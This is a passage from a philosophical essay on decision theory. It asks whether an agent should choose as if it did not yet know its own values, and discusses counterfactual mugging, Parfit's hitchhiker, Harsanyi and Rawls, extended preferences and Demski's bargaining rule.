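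More knowledge wouldn't make it possible to cooperate with agents who care only about their surroundings. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, distant beings who think a great deal about this kind of cooperation but care only about their own species, which couldn't survive under our laws of physics, so we can do nothing for them. If the rainbow-valuer wants rainbows only in its own world, nothing a distant puppy-valuer does can benefit it either. Many people may be like this to some extent, since they would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to charities that save children far away. Oesterheld treats concern for distant places as a precondition, so a subjectivist without it has no reason of this kind to cooperate.

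Caring about distant places isn't always enough for cooperation either. Oesterheld describes mathematicians who want each interesting theorem to be proved once, somewhere, and who are better at proving theorems than anyone else. They would probably have proved any theorem we proved for them anyway.

### Deciding what counts as cooperating

Real agents have many options, and it may be unclear which ones count as cooperating. A distant agent may also have different resources and a different idea of what it would mean to do nothing. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions an unpublished argument that these differences make this kind of cooperation irrelevant in practice. The paper answers that very different agents could all make the same abstract commitment to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way.

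One reader objected that intending to help is different from helping. Suppose I make the commitment today, and next year I have to give up something I value to help others. My choice then may be evidence only about agents facing a similar sacrifice, not about everyone who made the commitment. If so, the agents' different circumstances matter again as soon as anyone has to act. The objection seems right unless I act in order to keep the commitment, in which case my choice is also evidence about whether others keep theirs.

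Despite these difficulties, Oesterheld estimates that acting on his argument is as valuable as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in the resources of everyone in his position who shares his values. The estimate is a personal guess, and it depends on correlations that nobody knows how to measure.

Learning more about the other agents could remove the reason to cooperate. In Oesterheld's version of the letter game, a postal worker who predicts the players almost perfectly tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will keep. That player's choice is now almost no evidence about what the others will choose, so she keeps too. But the postal worker has told all the players something similar, which is why nearly all of them keep. They would have done better if they had all committed to giving before hearing the prediction.

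Oesterheld therefore recommends updateless choice. An updateless rainbow-valuer could keep making puppies even after learning that most puppy-valuers had made no rainbows. It could do this while knowing that it values rainbows, whereas value-updateless choice would require it to set that knowledge aside too.

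## The argument from commitments made before learning one's values

The argument for setting aside even the knowledge of one's own values begins with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which values play no special part. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* describes it. You are stranded in a desert without cash, and you will die unless you reach the city soon. A selfish man who predicts people's behaviour extremely accurately drives up. He will take you only if he predicts that you will withdraw $10,000 and give it to him once you arrive. He will have no way to make you pay once you are in the city.

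Paying in the city would cause nothing you want. It wouldn't be evidence of anything you want either, since you already know that you survived. So followers of both causal and evidential decision theory would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert.

Paying also violates William MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the best option when you are certain what each will bring. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but would still be happy to pay. In the desert, he would gladly strap on a bomb that would blow off his arm if he kept the money, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. He suspects that feelings about gratitude and promises affect people's judgments about the case. To remove their influence, he suggests replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious machine that wants you to burn the money and destroys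 itself before you reach the ATM.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a theory on which paying is rational. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they argue that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in the mind of anyone who predicts it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls the result "costless commitment", because a functional decision theorist pays the driver without needing to be bound in advance, while a causal decision theorist would have to pay somebody to remove the option of keeping the money. This works better the more accurate the driver's predictions are.

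A defender of the standard theories can reply that the hitchhiker's problem is being unable to bind themselves to a choice in advance, and that a theory isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents lack this ability. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) gave this reply about cases in which a series of individually sensible choices ends badly. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) shows that the reply has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

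The hitchhiker could have made a commitment in the desert. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers an agent that had never thought about its choice before facing it. The agent sees two transparent boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other $1 million. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million there only because it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that had committed itself to doing so could have expected $990,010, compared with $11,000 for one that would take both boxes. This agent now realizes that it would have liked to make that commitment, so it acts on a hypothetical commitment and leaves the $1,000.

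### A prize in a world that never came about

The hitchhiker gets a ride and the agent with the boxes gets a million dollars, but Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing. In a version with Carlsmith's sums, a perfectly honest predictor tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $1 million, but only if it predicted that you would pay $1,000 after tails. The coin landed tails, and the predictor asks you for $1,000. You had never heard of this arrangement, and you will never meet the predictor again.

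Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. (Nesov's own figures, $100 and $10,000, give $4,950.) An updateless agent therefore pays. Carlsmith replaces the coin with a remote digit of pi, to make it harder to justify paying by concern for a version of yourself in another quantum branch.

One of Nesov's readers tried to make paying seem less foolish by imagining that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had told you, "I'm sorry, I would have given you the money, but I could see that you would have refused to pay." You would then have wished that you were the sort of person who pays. Another reader gave a more ordinary case. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each, and the seller comes to your door while you are out. Your neighbour buys one for you, picks the wrong one, and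 asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him, but they also have to go on living next to him, and it isn't clear that he would have kept the prize if he had thought you would refuse to pay for a losing ticket.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent card game that also needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But Bob knows how she thinks. If her policy is to show low cards, he will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 25 cents. So if Alice follows the better policy, she should hide a low card even when she will play only once. She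 then loses 25 cents that she could have saved by showing it, because the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high.

Someone else objected to Nesov that a different predictor might reward people who would refuse to pay. If that predictor also offered $1 million, a policy of paying would still be better, judged in advance, if the chance of meeting that predictor instead of the original one was below about one third. So even after an updateless agent has met one of the predictors, what it should do depends on how likely each predictor is under its prior.

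### A prize the payer does not value

In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-serious essay posted on April Fools' Day, Scott Alexander applies the mugging to ethics. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before God decided, the poor person had resolved to give to the other if made rich, but only if the other would have done the same. Alexander admits that he does not resolve some problems, such as whether the poor person can really predict the rich one's choices. But he thinks that anyone who would pay the mugger might also give to the poor person, and would then be close to John Rawls's veil of ignorance.

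The rich person has to imagine having less money, but not wanting different things. The argument needs another step to apply to the rainbow-valuer. Suppose a predictor tells it, "If the coin that determined your values had landed tails, you would have valued puppies, and I would have made 10 puppies, but only if I predicted that you would give up 1 rainbow after heads. It landed heads, so please give up 1 rainbow." If we count a rainbow for the rainbow-valuer and a puppy for the puppy-valuer as one unit each, the expected value of a policy of giving up the rainbow was ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 units before the toss. The argument for giving up the rainbow is then as follows.

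1. An agent has reason to follow the policy it would have committed to from a suitable prior standpoint, even if it now knows that doing so will bring a loss.
2. This is true even if it never made the commitment and would have gained only in a world that did not come about.
3. A suitable standpoint can be one from which the agent does not yet know what it will value.
4. From that standpoint, it would have committed to giving up 1 rainbow after heads in return for 10 puppies after tails.
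5. Therefore, the rainbow-valuer has reason to give up the rainbow.

The hitchhiker supports the first premise and the mugging supports the second, but neither supports the third, because in each case a single utility function covers both the loss and the gain. The hitchhiker wants to live and to keep money, both in the desert and in the city. Someone who pays the mugger can agree that an extra million dollars would have been good in the world where the coin landed heads. For the rainbow-valuer, however, the world where the coin landed tails has ten more puppies and nothing that it values.

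Updateless decision theory doesn't by itself remove this difference. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai describes an agent whose program contains a list of the worlds it cares about and a utility function over what happens in them. When the agent makes an observation, it keeps every world on the list and chooses the response that makes them go best overall. Its utility function stays the same. If such a rainbow-valuer cares about rainbows in both worlds, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −½ of a rainbow, so it refuses, even though it would pay the mugger if it could turn the dollars into rainbows. To get it to pay, we would have to make it value-updateless.

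Demski models uncertainty about values as uncertainty about the world, which suggests a way to defend the third premise. In his model, a single utility function scores the world by whichever values are the right ones. We could similarly write a function that counts rainbows if the coin landed heads and puppies if tails. By that function, paying the predictor is worth 4.5 units, and the case has the same mathematical form as the mugging.

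But the rainbow-valuer may not have this combined function. Both functions rank outcomes the same way after heads, so no ordinary choice between rainbows and puppies would reveal which one the agent has. They differ in how they rank outcomes after tails. An agent with the combined function wants puppies in the tails world, which is already a kind of cross-world value. A plain subjectivist can agree that such an agent has reason to pay, since it cares about what its counterpart would have got. The disputed claim is that an agent without this concern should choose as if it had it.

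Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for functional decision theory partly on results. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality did not produce the best outcomes "as measured in utility", because people would then have to hide decision theory textbooks from those they love. This is a strong argument about the hitchhiker, who is alive because he pays. It is harder to apply to the rainbow-valuer, because there are two utility functions by which to measure outcomes. Rainbow-valuers who pay end up with fewer rainbows than those who refuse. Paying does better only when measured by an average of the two functions, which neither agent wants to maximize.

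*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests understanding such cases as something like cooperation with your past self. That is natural for the hitchhiker, whose past self needed the ride. But the rainbow-valuer has always valued rainbows, so it has no past self that was waiting to find out what it would value.

A symmetrical version of the offer would be easier to accept. Suppose that after either result, the predictor asks the agent to give up 1 unit of what it values, and gives it 10 units if it would also have agreed after the other result. An agent that would agree either way ends up 9 rainbows better off after heads and 9 puppies better off after tails. Each possible agent gains by its own standards, so we don't have to decide how many puppies are worth a rainbow. The rainbow-valuer's gain still depends on what the puppy-valuer would have done, so it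 needs a reason to expect the two to choose alike. This brings the case close to correlated choice. In the original offer, the rainbow-valuer has no such gain to expect, and only the prior standpoint favours agreeing.

### When values reach across worlds

Each agent in the predictor's offer could care only about its own world, because the predictor connects the two worlds. Without a predictor, only the agents' values can connect them. Demski's two calculations in *Geometric UDT* show how much depends on whether those values do.

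The odds are again even. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are the thing to value, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The first calculation includes only the world in which those values hold, while the second gives equal weight to what happens in the other world. The table shows the expected value of each policy.

| Policy | Values concern only their own world | Values count both worlds equally |
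|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what you find you value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what you find you don't value | 0 | 95 |

If agents' values concern only their own world, the best policy is to make whatever one turns out to value, so the veil of ignorance doesn't automatically favour sharing. In the opening example, no predictor is watching and neither agent cares about the other's world, so even a fully value-updateless rainbow-valuer would make only rainbows. Making puppies after heads would benefit nobody, since a puppy-valuer in the world after tails would have no interest in them.

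In the second calculation, always making rainbows beats making what one values, by 100 to 95. There is a 50% chance that rainbows are the thing to value, in which case always making them produces 100 units in each of the two worlds, so the policy's expected value is ½ × (100 + 100). An agent that makes what it values gets 100 from its own world if it values rainbows or 90 if it values puppies, and nothing from the other world, for an average of 95. It no longer matters which world a rainbow is in. From the prior standpoint, filling any world with rainbows is worth 50 and filling it with puppies is worth 45, so the best policy fills both with rainbows.

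The result holds even if an agent's values give other worlds somewhat less weight than this. If an agent gives the other world a fraction k of the weight it gives its own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + k), which exceeds 95 when k is more than 0.9. If puppies were worth only 20, k would only have to exceed 0.2. The less puppies are worth on the common scale, the less an agent has to care about other worlds for giving up puppies altogether to be best from the prior standpoint.

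The puppy-valuer would then have to make rainbows in its own world, and would get no puppies from the other world in return. If we swap the numbers, so that puppies are worth 100 and rainbows 90, the rainbow-valuer has to give up all its rainbows instead. So choosing before one knows one's values can mean abandoning them completely. It leads to sharing only in some cases, such as when returns diminish, as in the square-root trade. This should trouble anyone who finds the argument attractive because a fair division seems right. It also troubles Demski, who proposes a bargain between the two sets of values so that neither can be ignored.

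One of Demski's readers argued that we should always make rainbows. If we don't care which world we are in under either hypothesis about our values, the reader said, we needn't find out which world it is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that it depends on what the even odds represent. If our preferences really are half for rainbows and half for puppies, we should make rainbows. If we have definite values but don't yet know what they are, making rainbows might be a catastrophe that we could have avoided by finding out. Another reader suggested that people want a machine to follow a good process for discovering what they value, rather than average over their possible values.

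The rainbow-valuer is neither half devoted to puppies nor unsure what it values, so Demski's descriptions don't fit it. The even odds are those of the coin flip that produced it, and the argument for value-updateless choice is supposed to apply even though the rainbow-valuer knows how the coin landed.

### Deals made before anyone exists

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, considers a more general form of the argument, which he calls "pre-existence deals". In these deals, agents would abide by the agreement they would have reached before any of them existed, using a prior over all the values an agent might have. They would disregard their own existence. Armstrong rejects such deals. He thinks the arguments for them only superficially resemble the arguments for functional and updateless decision theory.

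Armstrong objects that an agent that first hears of the mugging after losing the toss has no selfish reason to turn itself into one that pays. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet predictors does have such a reason, because it will end up richer. He compares the first agent to someone who learns that a payment depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. They could rush to commit themselves before working out the answer, but it would be better just to check. Similarly, Armstrong thinks that an agent lucky enough to learn which side it is on before committing itself gains nothing by committing as if it didn't know.

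Still, a sensible agent will think about muggings in general and prepare for them early, but it can't prepare before it exists. As Armstrong puts it, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." Suppose somebody tells you that you had an even chance of being born with radically different values, which you now consider stupid. You could only lose by serving those values, even from the first moment of your life.

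He allows some exceptions, in which the agent gets something it already values. If somebody had simulated both possible agents before creating either, the simulations could have made a deal, and an agent that suspected it was still in the simulation might have reason to agree. A network of existing agents could also enforce such deals by penalizing those who break them. And if other possible worlds are real and we care about what happens in them, we can trade with their inhabitants as we would with distant agents in our own universe.

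Elsewhere in his *Acausal trade* series, Armstrong works out the terms of a pre-existence deal by imagining disembodied souls, one for each utility function, who negotiate before the universe begins. He has them weight each function by the probability that an agent with that function will exist, because equal weights would count an agent with almost no chance of existing as much as one certain to exist. If the rainbow-valuer had an 80% chance of existing and the puppy-valuer 20%, the souls would agree to maximize 0.8 × rainbows + 0.2 × puppies, with each term in its agent's own units of utility. The rainbow-valuer would then give up as much as a quarter of a unit of its own utility to produce one unit for the puppy-valuer.

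Armstrong then changes one assumption, so that a soul benefits only if its agent comes to exist. Since the coin could produce only one of the two agents, puppies in the world after heads would not benefit the puppy-valuer's soul, and the rainbow-valuer would owe it nothing. The first column of Demski's table shows the same result. An imaginary negotiation before birth helps the never-created agent only if its utility function counts what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist.

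A similar idea came up in an online discussion about identical copies of a selfish program. Each copy will end up caring only about what happens to itself, but before it has observed anything, it can't tell which copy it is. One participant argued that a very intelligent program would at that point rewrite its utility function as a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, with weights equal to its probability of being each copy. It would then cooperate with the others without needing to trade. Critics replied that a program might be unable to rewrite itself before making observations, or might not know that it had copies.

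If the program can rewrite itself in time, the copies' agreement is easy to understand. They have the same code and begin with the same aim, to benefit whichever copy they turn out to be, and each can expect the agreement to serve that aim. If the rainbow-valuer's creator built it after the toss, already valuing rainbows, it had no chance to commit itself before it had its values. The creator could instead have made a single machine that started up, looked at the coin and acquired its values accordingly. But that machine would have had reason to commit itself at the start only if it already wanted its future values to be satisfied, whatever they were.

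### Double counting and how far back to go

Paul Christiano takes the idea of an early standpoint more seriously than Armstrong does. In *The golden rule* (2014), he traced his unusual moral views to interpreting the golden rule to mean that he should treat other people's preferences about coming into existence as he would treat his own. He later discussed the rule with Wei Dai in an exchange about which AI systems would be good successors to humanity even if they didn't share our values.

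Dai asked whether Christiano meant the golden rule to apply to an agent's values, which are the input to its decision theory, or to its policy, which is the output. Someone who values aliens directly and also chooses updatelessly might count the same intuition twice and end up too nice. Suppose we give the aliens' utility half the weight of our own, while they care nothing for ours. If we then choose as though we were equally likely to have been them, their utility gets a weight of ¾ (½ × ½ from our values plus ½ from theirs), while ours gets only ½.

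Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition he has before he makes detailed judgments about decision theory or values, and even before he separates the two. If he learned that decision theory explained the intuition, it would become weaker evidence about what he values, and vice versa, though he might endorse some double counting anyway. Letting one explanation weaken the case for the other seems sensible when an intuition's source is unclear. It also means that people who feel they owe something to the values they might have had can't treat this feeling as independent support for both kinder values and value-updateless choice.

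Dai also distinguished successors that would do good by our standards from those that would help only indirectly, because our decision to hand over control to them is correlated with other agents' decisions to hand over control to AI systems we would like. Christiano thought the distinction made sense but was hard to apply, partly because it is unclear how far behind the veil of ignorance to go. One could describe an agent either as updateless about its values or as having definite values and using its choices to influence agents with other values. He suspected the difference might be only semantic.

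The difference between relying on correlation and being value-updateless may be semantic in a large universe where rainbow-valuers and puppy-valuers both exist and make the same choices. But if there is only one world and one coin, the rainbow-valuer has no puppy-valuer to influence. A rainbow-valuer that relies on correlation then has no reason to pay the predictor in the one-sided case, while a value-updateless one would still pay.

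A similar hope came up in a discussion of whether decision theory would lead powerful AI systems to treat humans well. One participant placed most of their hope in a theory that has an agent choose as if it were uncertain which agent it is, though they admitted that the idea might be crazy. Another replied that an agent that already knows its values has no incentive to adopt such a theory. If its choices are correlated with those of agents who have other values, they argued, it can cooperate with them without forgetting its own. They added that its guess behind the veil about what it might value could differ greatly from what agents elsewhere actually want, which would limit what it gained.

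Carlsmith is sympathetic to paying in both the desert and the mugging, but finds it unclear how to choose a standpoint even when values stay fixed. There may have been no time when you knew about the predictor's offer but not the digit of pi, in which case nobody ever occupied that standpoint. Going back to an actual earlier self is also risky, since as a child you might have belonged to a religion you now reject. Carlsmith asks whether we should go back further still, to a soul that hasn't yet entered any world, and what features such a soul would have. For the argument about rainbows and puppies, the soul would have to lack both agents' values but still have some way to prefer one policy to another.

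## Who chooses before having values, and how values are weighed

A soul with no values would have no reason to accept the predictor's offer, because it wouldn't prefer ten puppies to one rainbow, or anything to anything else. Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that a veil of ignorance is useless if it takes away all the chooser's preferences. So anyone who chooses before the coin lands must already want something. The natural candidate is a second-order aim, an aim about one's own values: "Let my values be satisfied, whatever they turn out to be."

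### Wanting one's values satisfied, whatever they are

The rainbow-valuer would refuse the pill that would make it value puppies, even if its materials were nearly useless for making rainbows but excellent for making puppies. It would make its few rainbows instead. An agent that wanted its values satisfied, whatever they were, would take the pill and then get a great deal of what it wanted, so the rainbow-valuer doesn't have this aim. John Rawls was suspicious of people who would take such a pill. He called them "bare persons" because they would drop any attachment or loyalty for a more satisfying life.

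Even if the rainbow-valuer has reason to make rainbows only because it values them, as a subjectivist would say, it doesn't follow that it aims to get whatever it values. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) explains what is wrong with this kind of inference. Imagine somebody who cares more about comfort and less about excitement as they get older. A formula for their utility could include their age, and the result might go up as they age, but it wouldn't follow that they want to be older. Their age is a cause of their preferences, while comfort and excitement are the objects. Similarly, the coin toss caused the rainbow-valuer's desire, but the object of that desire is rainbows, not whatever the coin would have made it want.

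People's aims about their own values often favour particular values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would like to value frivolity a little more. Giang expects that spending time with his friend Gail would gradually change him. This differs from wanting his values satisfied whatever they are, because he prefers having some values to having others.

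In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, Demski distinguishes wanting "our values to be satisfied, whatever they are" from what nosy neighbours want. A nosy rainbow-valuer wants rainbows even in the world after tails, where the soul would want puppies. A rainbow-valuer that cares only about its own world has no preference about the other. A subjectivist who shares the soul's aim has some reason to accept the predictor's offer, but subjectivism does not require that aim.

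### What Harsanyi and Rawls let the chooser know

The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose for their society if they set aside who they were. They disagreed about how much else the chooser should know.

Harsanyi wanted to separate moral judgments from personal preferences. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he has to compare capitalism with socialism as if he had the same chance of occupying each position in society. He may know everything about the people in those positions, including what they want and how strongly. He only has to disregard which of them he is. If there are n people with utilities U₁ to Uₙ, his expected utility is

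(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

so he should choose the society with the highest average utility.

Rawls's choosers don't know their social position, their talents or what they value, and they don't use probabilities of being one person or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that, in Rawls's view, they would choose equal basic rights, fair equality of opportunity and a guaranteed minimum of "all-purpose means" for pursuing their various interests. Harsanyi thought it was irrational to choose by guarding against the worst position one might occupy, as Rawls's choosers do.

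Since Rawls's choosers don't know their own values, he had to supply them with a motive, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that he did so by stipulation. That is reasonable if he is describing what fairness between citizens requires. But someone who wants to persuade the rainbow-valuer can't just stipulate an aim it doesn't have.

The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about puppies. Harsanyi's observer, with an even chance of being either agent, would accept the predictor's offer if a puppy counted for as much as a rainbow. Rawls's choosers would care more about the means each agent has. Whichever agent the coin produces has the same materials and can use them as it likes, so neither result seems unfair by their standard. But both men were thinking about people who share a society, and the rainbow-valuer and the puppy-valuer never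 exist in the same world.

### Ranking lives together with their tastes

Harsanyi's observer has to compare being one person, with that person's tastes, to being another, with theirs. Preferences between such options are called extended preferences. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena has an ordinary preference for meat and Laurence has one for fish. Makena has an extended preference if she would rather be herself, with her own tastes, eating meat, than be Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish.

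If observers had different extended preferences, they could reach different moral conclusions. Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences must be the same. When two people's preferences differ, something has caused the difference, such as their upbringing. He proposed including all these causes in the descriptions of the lives that people are comparing, so that nothing would be left to make them disagree.

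Broome replies that even when the description includes a cause, that cause still influences the person making the comparison. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows he would value knowledge less if he were a financial adviser, but he does value it, and he says of his values, "I cannot escape them".

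Harsanyi's second argument is that if I took on all your characteristics, nothing of my own personality would remain, so your life would be as good for me as it is for you. He concluded that rational people who knew all the facts should rank lives in the same way. Broome accepts that the life would be equally good for either of us, but he denies that rational people must agree on how it compares with other lives. Lives contain different kinds of goods, and he doubts that any objective scale ranks every amount of one against every amount of another. He values adding to knowledge, the financial adviser values a luxurious lifestyle, and neither need be irrational or misinformed.

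The rainbow-valuer and the puppy-valuer would disagree even more sharply. The rainbow-valuer would rather be itself with one rainbow than be the puppy-valuer with a thousand puppies, and the puppy-valuer would prefer the reverse. The soul will refuse the predictor's offer if it has the rainbow-valuer's extended preferences and accept if it has the puppy-valuer's.

In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) is sure that we can compare how well off different people are, but he thinks the comparison must rest on something other than preferences. He counts this against the view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being. A subjectivist about reasons could agree, but the exchange rate between puppies and rainbows would then come from outside both agents' values, and the rainbow-valuer could ask why it should care about that rate.

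Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, doubts that people can put themselves in another's place so completely. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing a life as Cleopatra with a life as Shakespeare. Plausibly, she couldn't have been born in the first century BC and still have been Sue Dean. If she remembers who she is, she is comparing two fictions, but if she forgets, she loses information she needs to choose well, such as whether her parents indoctrinated her. Her preference might also have nothing to do with which life is better for the person living it. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment might prefer being a wrongdoer who goes to prison to being one who escapes.

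Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. Sue cares wholeheartedly about Cleopatra, without imagining being her, and asks whether it would be better for Cleopatra to die of a snakebite or to spend her life in a Roman prison. Sue can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so when she compares the two, she judges which is better off. Since people may judge differently, Adler suggests a "Pooling Rule", under which one person is at least as well off as another only if everybody judges so. Where people disagree, the rule may leave the two lives unranked.

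Greaves and Lederman object that a judgment about who is better off is a belief, so it can't show that such comparisons rest on preferences. They think extended preferences make sense without a veil, since Makena can prefer being Laurence while knowing that she isn't, just as a sick person can prefer being well. But they find a problem in combining different people's extended preferences. Suppose Olga and Neil would each rather live in world 1 than in world 2. Everyone, including the two of them, would also rather be Olga in world 2 than Neil in world 1, and would rather be Neil in world 2 than Olga in world 1. If we respect what each wants for their own life and what everyone agrees on, we have to rank the four lives in a circle:

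Olga in 1 > Olga in 2 > Neil in 1 > Neil in 2 > Olga in 1.

A companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, describes a further problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper recommends dropping the condition that the combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Adler's account wouldn't help the puppy-valuer much either. The puppy-valuer wants puppies to exist even where it will never see them. Adler excludes such wishes from well-being, as in Derek Parfit's example of wanting a stranger to recover from an illness. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never finds out, Parfit's life hasn't gone better. So somebody who cared wholeheartedly about the puppy-valuer might think that most of the puppies it wants wouldn't benefit it.

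### How many puppies are worth a rainbow

Suppose the soul does want its future values satisfied, and gives each agent a probability of one half. It still needs a common scale for their utilities. In Demski's calculation for agents that care equally about both worlds, a world full of rainbows was worth 100 and a world full of puppies 90, so always making rainbows was worth 100 and always making puppies 90. If we double the puppy-valuer's numbers, so that a world full of puppies is worth 180, always making rainbows is still worth 100, but making what one values is now worth 140 and always making puppies 180. The best policy is then to fill both worlds with puppies instead of rainbows.

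The puppy-valuer's preferences haven't changed. It ranks every outcome, and every gamble between outcomes, exactly as it did before. Broome's example of comfort and excitement shows why the numbers can't settle the matter. If the person is t years old, has c units of comfort and has e units of excitement, we can write their utility as

(t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

When they have more comfort than excitement, this number rises with age. But if we divide the formula by t/100, we get

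log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which represents the same preferences at every age and falls with age as long as e is more than 1. Within one age, both formulas rank everything alike, and neither tells us whether it is better to be young or old. A function that counts rainbows after heads and puppies after tails has the same limitation. It represents what each agent prefers, but we can multiply the puppy part by any positive number without misdescribing either of them.

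If each agent cares only about its own world, the choice of scale doesn't affect Demski's calculation, because making what one values is best for both agents on any scale. The scale does affect whether the predictor's offer is a good one, because giving up one rainbow for ten puppies is worthwhile from the prior standpoint only if a puppy counts for more than a tenth of a rainbow.

We could instead give each agent's best outcome a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0, which Pettigrew discusses as the Zero-One Rule. If both agents care about both worlds, filling both with rainbows scores 1 for the rainbow-valuer and 0 for the puppy-valuer, an average of ½. Filling both with puppies also averages ½, and so does giving each agent one world. The soul would have no reason to prefer one of these policies over the others.

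### Demski's bargain between sets of values

Demski's *Geometric UDT* needs no common scale because it treats the sets of values as parties to a bargain. It was designed for a machine that is uncertain about human values, but we can apply it to the two agents.

1. The fallback is what an agent would do if it simply learned its values and acted on them. The rainbow-valuer would make rainbows and the puppy-valuer would make puppies.
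2. For each set of values, we work out how much better a policy does than the fallback.
3. We choose the policy for which the product of these gains is largest.

This is Nash's bargaining solution. If we double the puppy-valuer's numbers, every product doubles, so the same policy still has the highest product. One reader pointed out that multiplying two losses also gives a positive product, so we have to exclude policies that leave anyone worse off than the fallback.

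In the example where both agents care equally about both worlds, the bargain changes nothing. Let s be the total amount of rainbows in the two worlds, where 1 is enough to fill one world. The rainbow-valuer's utility is 100s and the puppy-valuer's is 90(2 − s). Under the fallback, s is 1, so their gains are

100(s − 1) and 90(1 − s).

If one is positive, the other is negative, so s has to stay at 1 and each agent gets what it would have had without a deal. This prevents the soul from sacrificing all the puppies for the sake of rainbows, as Demski intended, but it also gives the rainbow-valuer no reason to make any puppies.

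The bargain makes a difference when returns diminish. In the square-root trade, each agent gets 10 without a deal and about 14.1 if both split their materials evenly. An even split maximizes the product of their gains, so the rainbow-valuer should spend half its materials on puppies, assuming it cares about the rainbows in the puppy-valuer's world.

Under Demski's rule, the rainbow-valuer would also refuse the predictor's one-sided offer, since giving up a rainbow leaves it worse off than the fallback. It would accept the symmetrical version, in which each possible agent gains 9 units. I think this is a more reasonable result than maximizing the average gives. But it removes the main reason for wanting a value-updateless theory, which was to support a sacrifice that brings the rainbow-valuer nothing it wants.

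The rule fails when two sets of values are exact opposites. Suppose the coin could also have produced a rainbow-hater, whose utility is always minus the rainbow-valuer's. If a policy would give the puppy-valuer 50 more units without affecting the other two, the product of the gains is 0 × 0 × 50 = 0. Doing nothing also gives 0, so the rule ranks the two options equally, even though the policy helps one person and harms no one. If every set of values has an exact opposite, no policy can benefit anyone without harming someone else. Demski suggests looking for a "winning coalition" and bargaining only within it, but then somebody has to decide whose values to leave out.

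### Whose values count, and how far back to go

The coin's two sides make the choice of values look simpler than it is. Suppose the creator first picked one of three coins at random. One would decide between rainbows and puppies, and the other two between puppies and paperclips. The creator picked the rainbows-or-puppies coin, and it landed heads. Just before the toss, the chances were ½ for rainbows and ½ for puppies. Before the creator picked a coin, they were 1/6 for rainbows, ½ for puppies and ⅓ for paperclips.

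Suppose each possible agent cares equally about every world, and a world full of paperclips is worth 90 to an agent that values them. A soul choosing just before the toss would fill every world with rainbows, since ½ × 100 is more than ½ × 90. For a soul choosing one step earlier, the expected values are about 17 for rainbows (1/6 × 100), 45 for puppies and 30 for paperclips, so it would fill every world with puppies. The actual rainbow-valuer is the same in both cases, so whether it should give up all its rainbows depends only on whether we start before or after the creator picked the coin.

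The earliest starting point would be Carlsmith's soul that has not yet entered any world. In *Can you control the past?*, he wonders whether it would know basic logic, and what probability it would give to being born as a square circle. How much the soul knows matters in the version of the story where a digit of pi determined the agent's values. A soul that knew the digit would give the puppy-valuer no weight, while one that couldn't calculate the digit might give the puppy-valuer a weight of one half.

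Carlsmith also doubts that we could work out what such a soul would choose. It might commit to paying the driver in the desert. Or it might commit to never getting into the car, so that its younger self would have a reason not to wander into deserts.

Including every possible set of values wouldn't make the choice usefully neutral. If the soul thought it was as likely to have any utility function as the exact opposite, the two would cancel and every policy would have the same expected utility. To get any advice from the soul, we have to give some values more weight than their opposites. The coin gives us a reason to do this if we start just before the toss, but it doesn't give us a reason to start there.

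Demski remarks that in updateless decision theory, probabilities seem more like a "caring measure" of how much an agent cares about what happens in each possible branch. This makes the choice of a prior easier to understand but gives the rainbow-valuer less reason to defer to it. If the weight of the world after tails depends on how much the agent cares about it, a subjectivist will look to the agent's own values for that weight, which may be zero.

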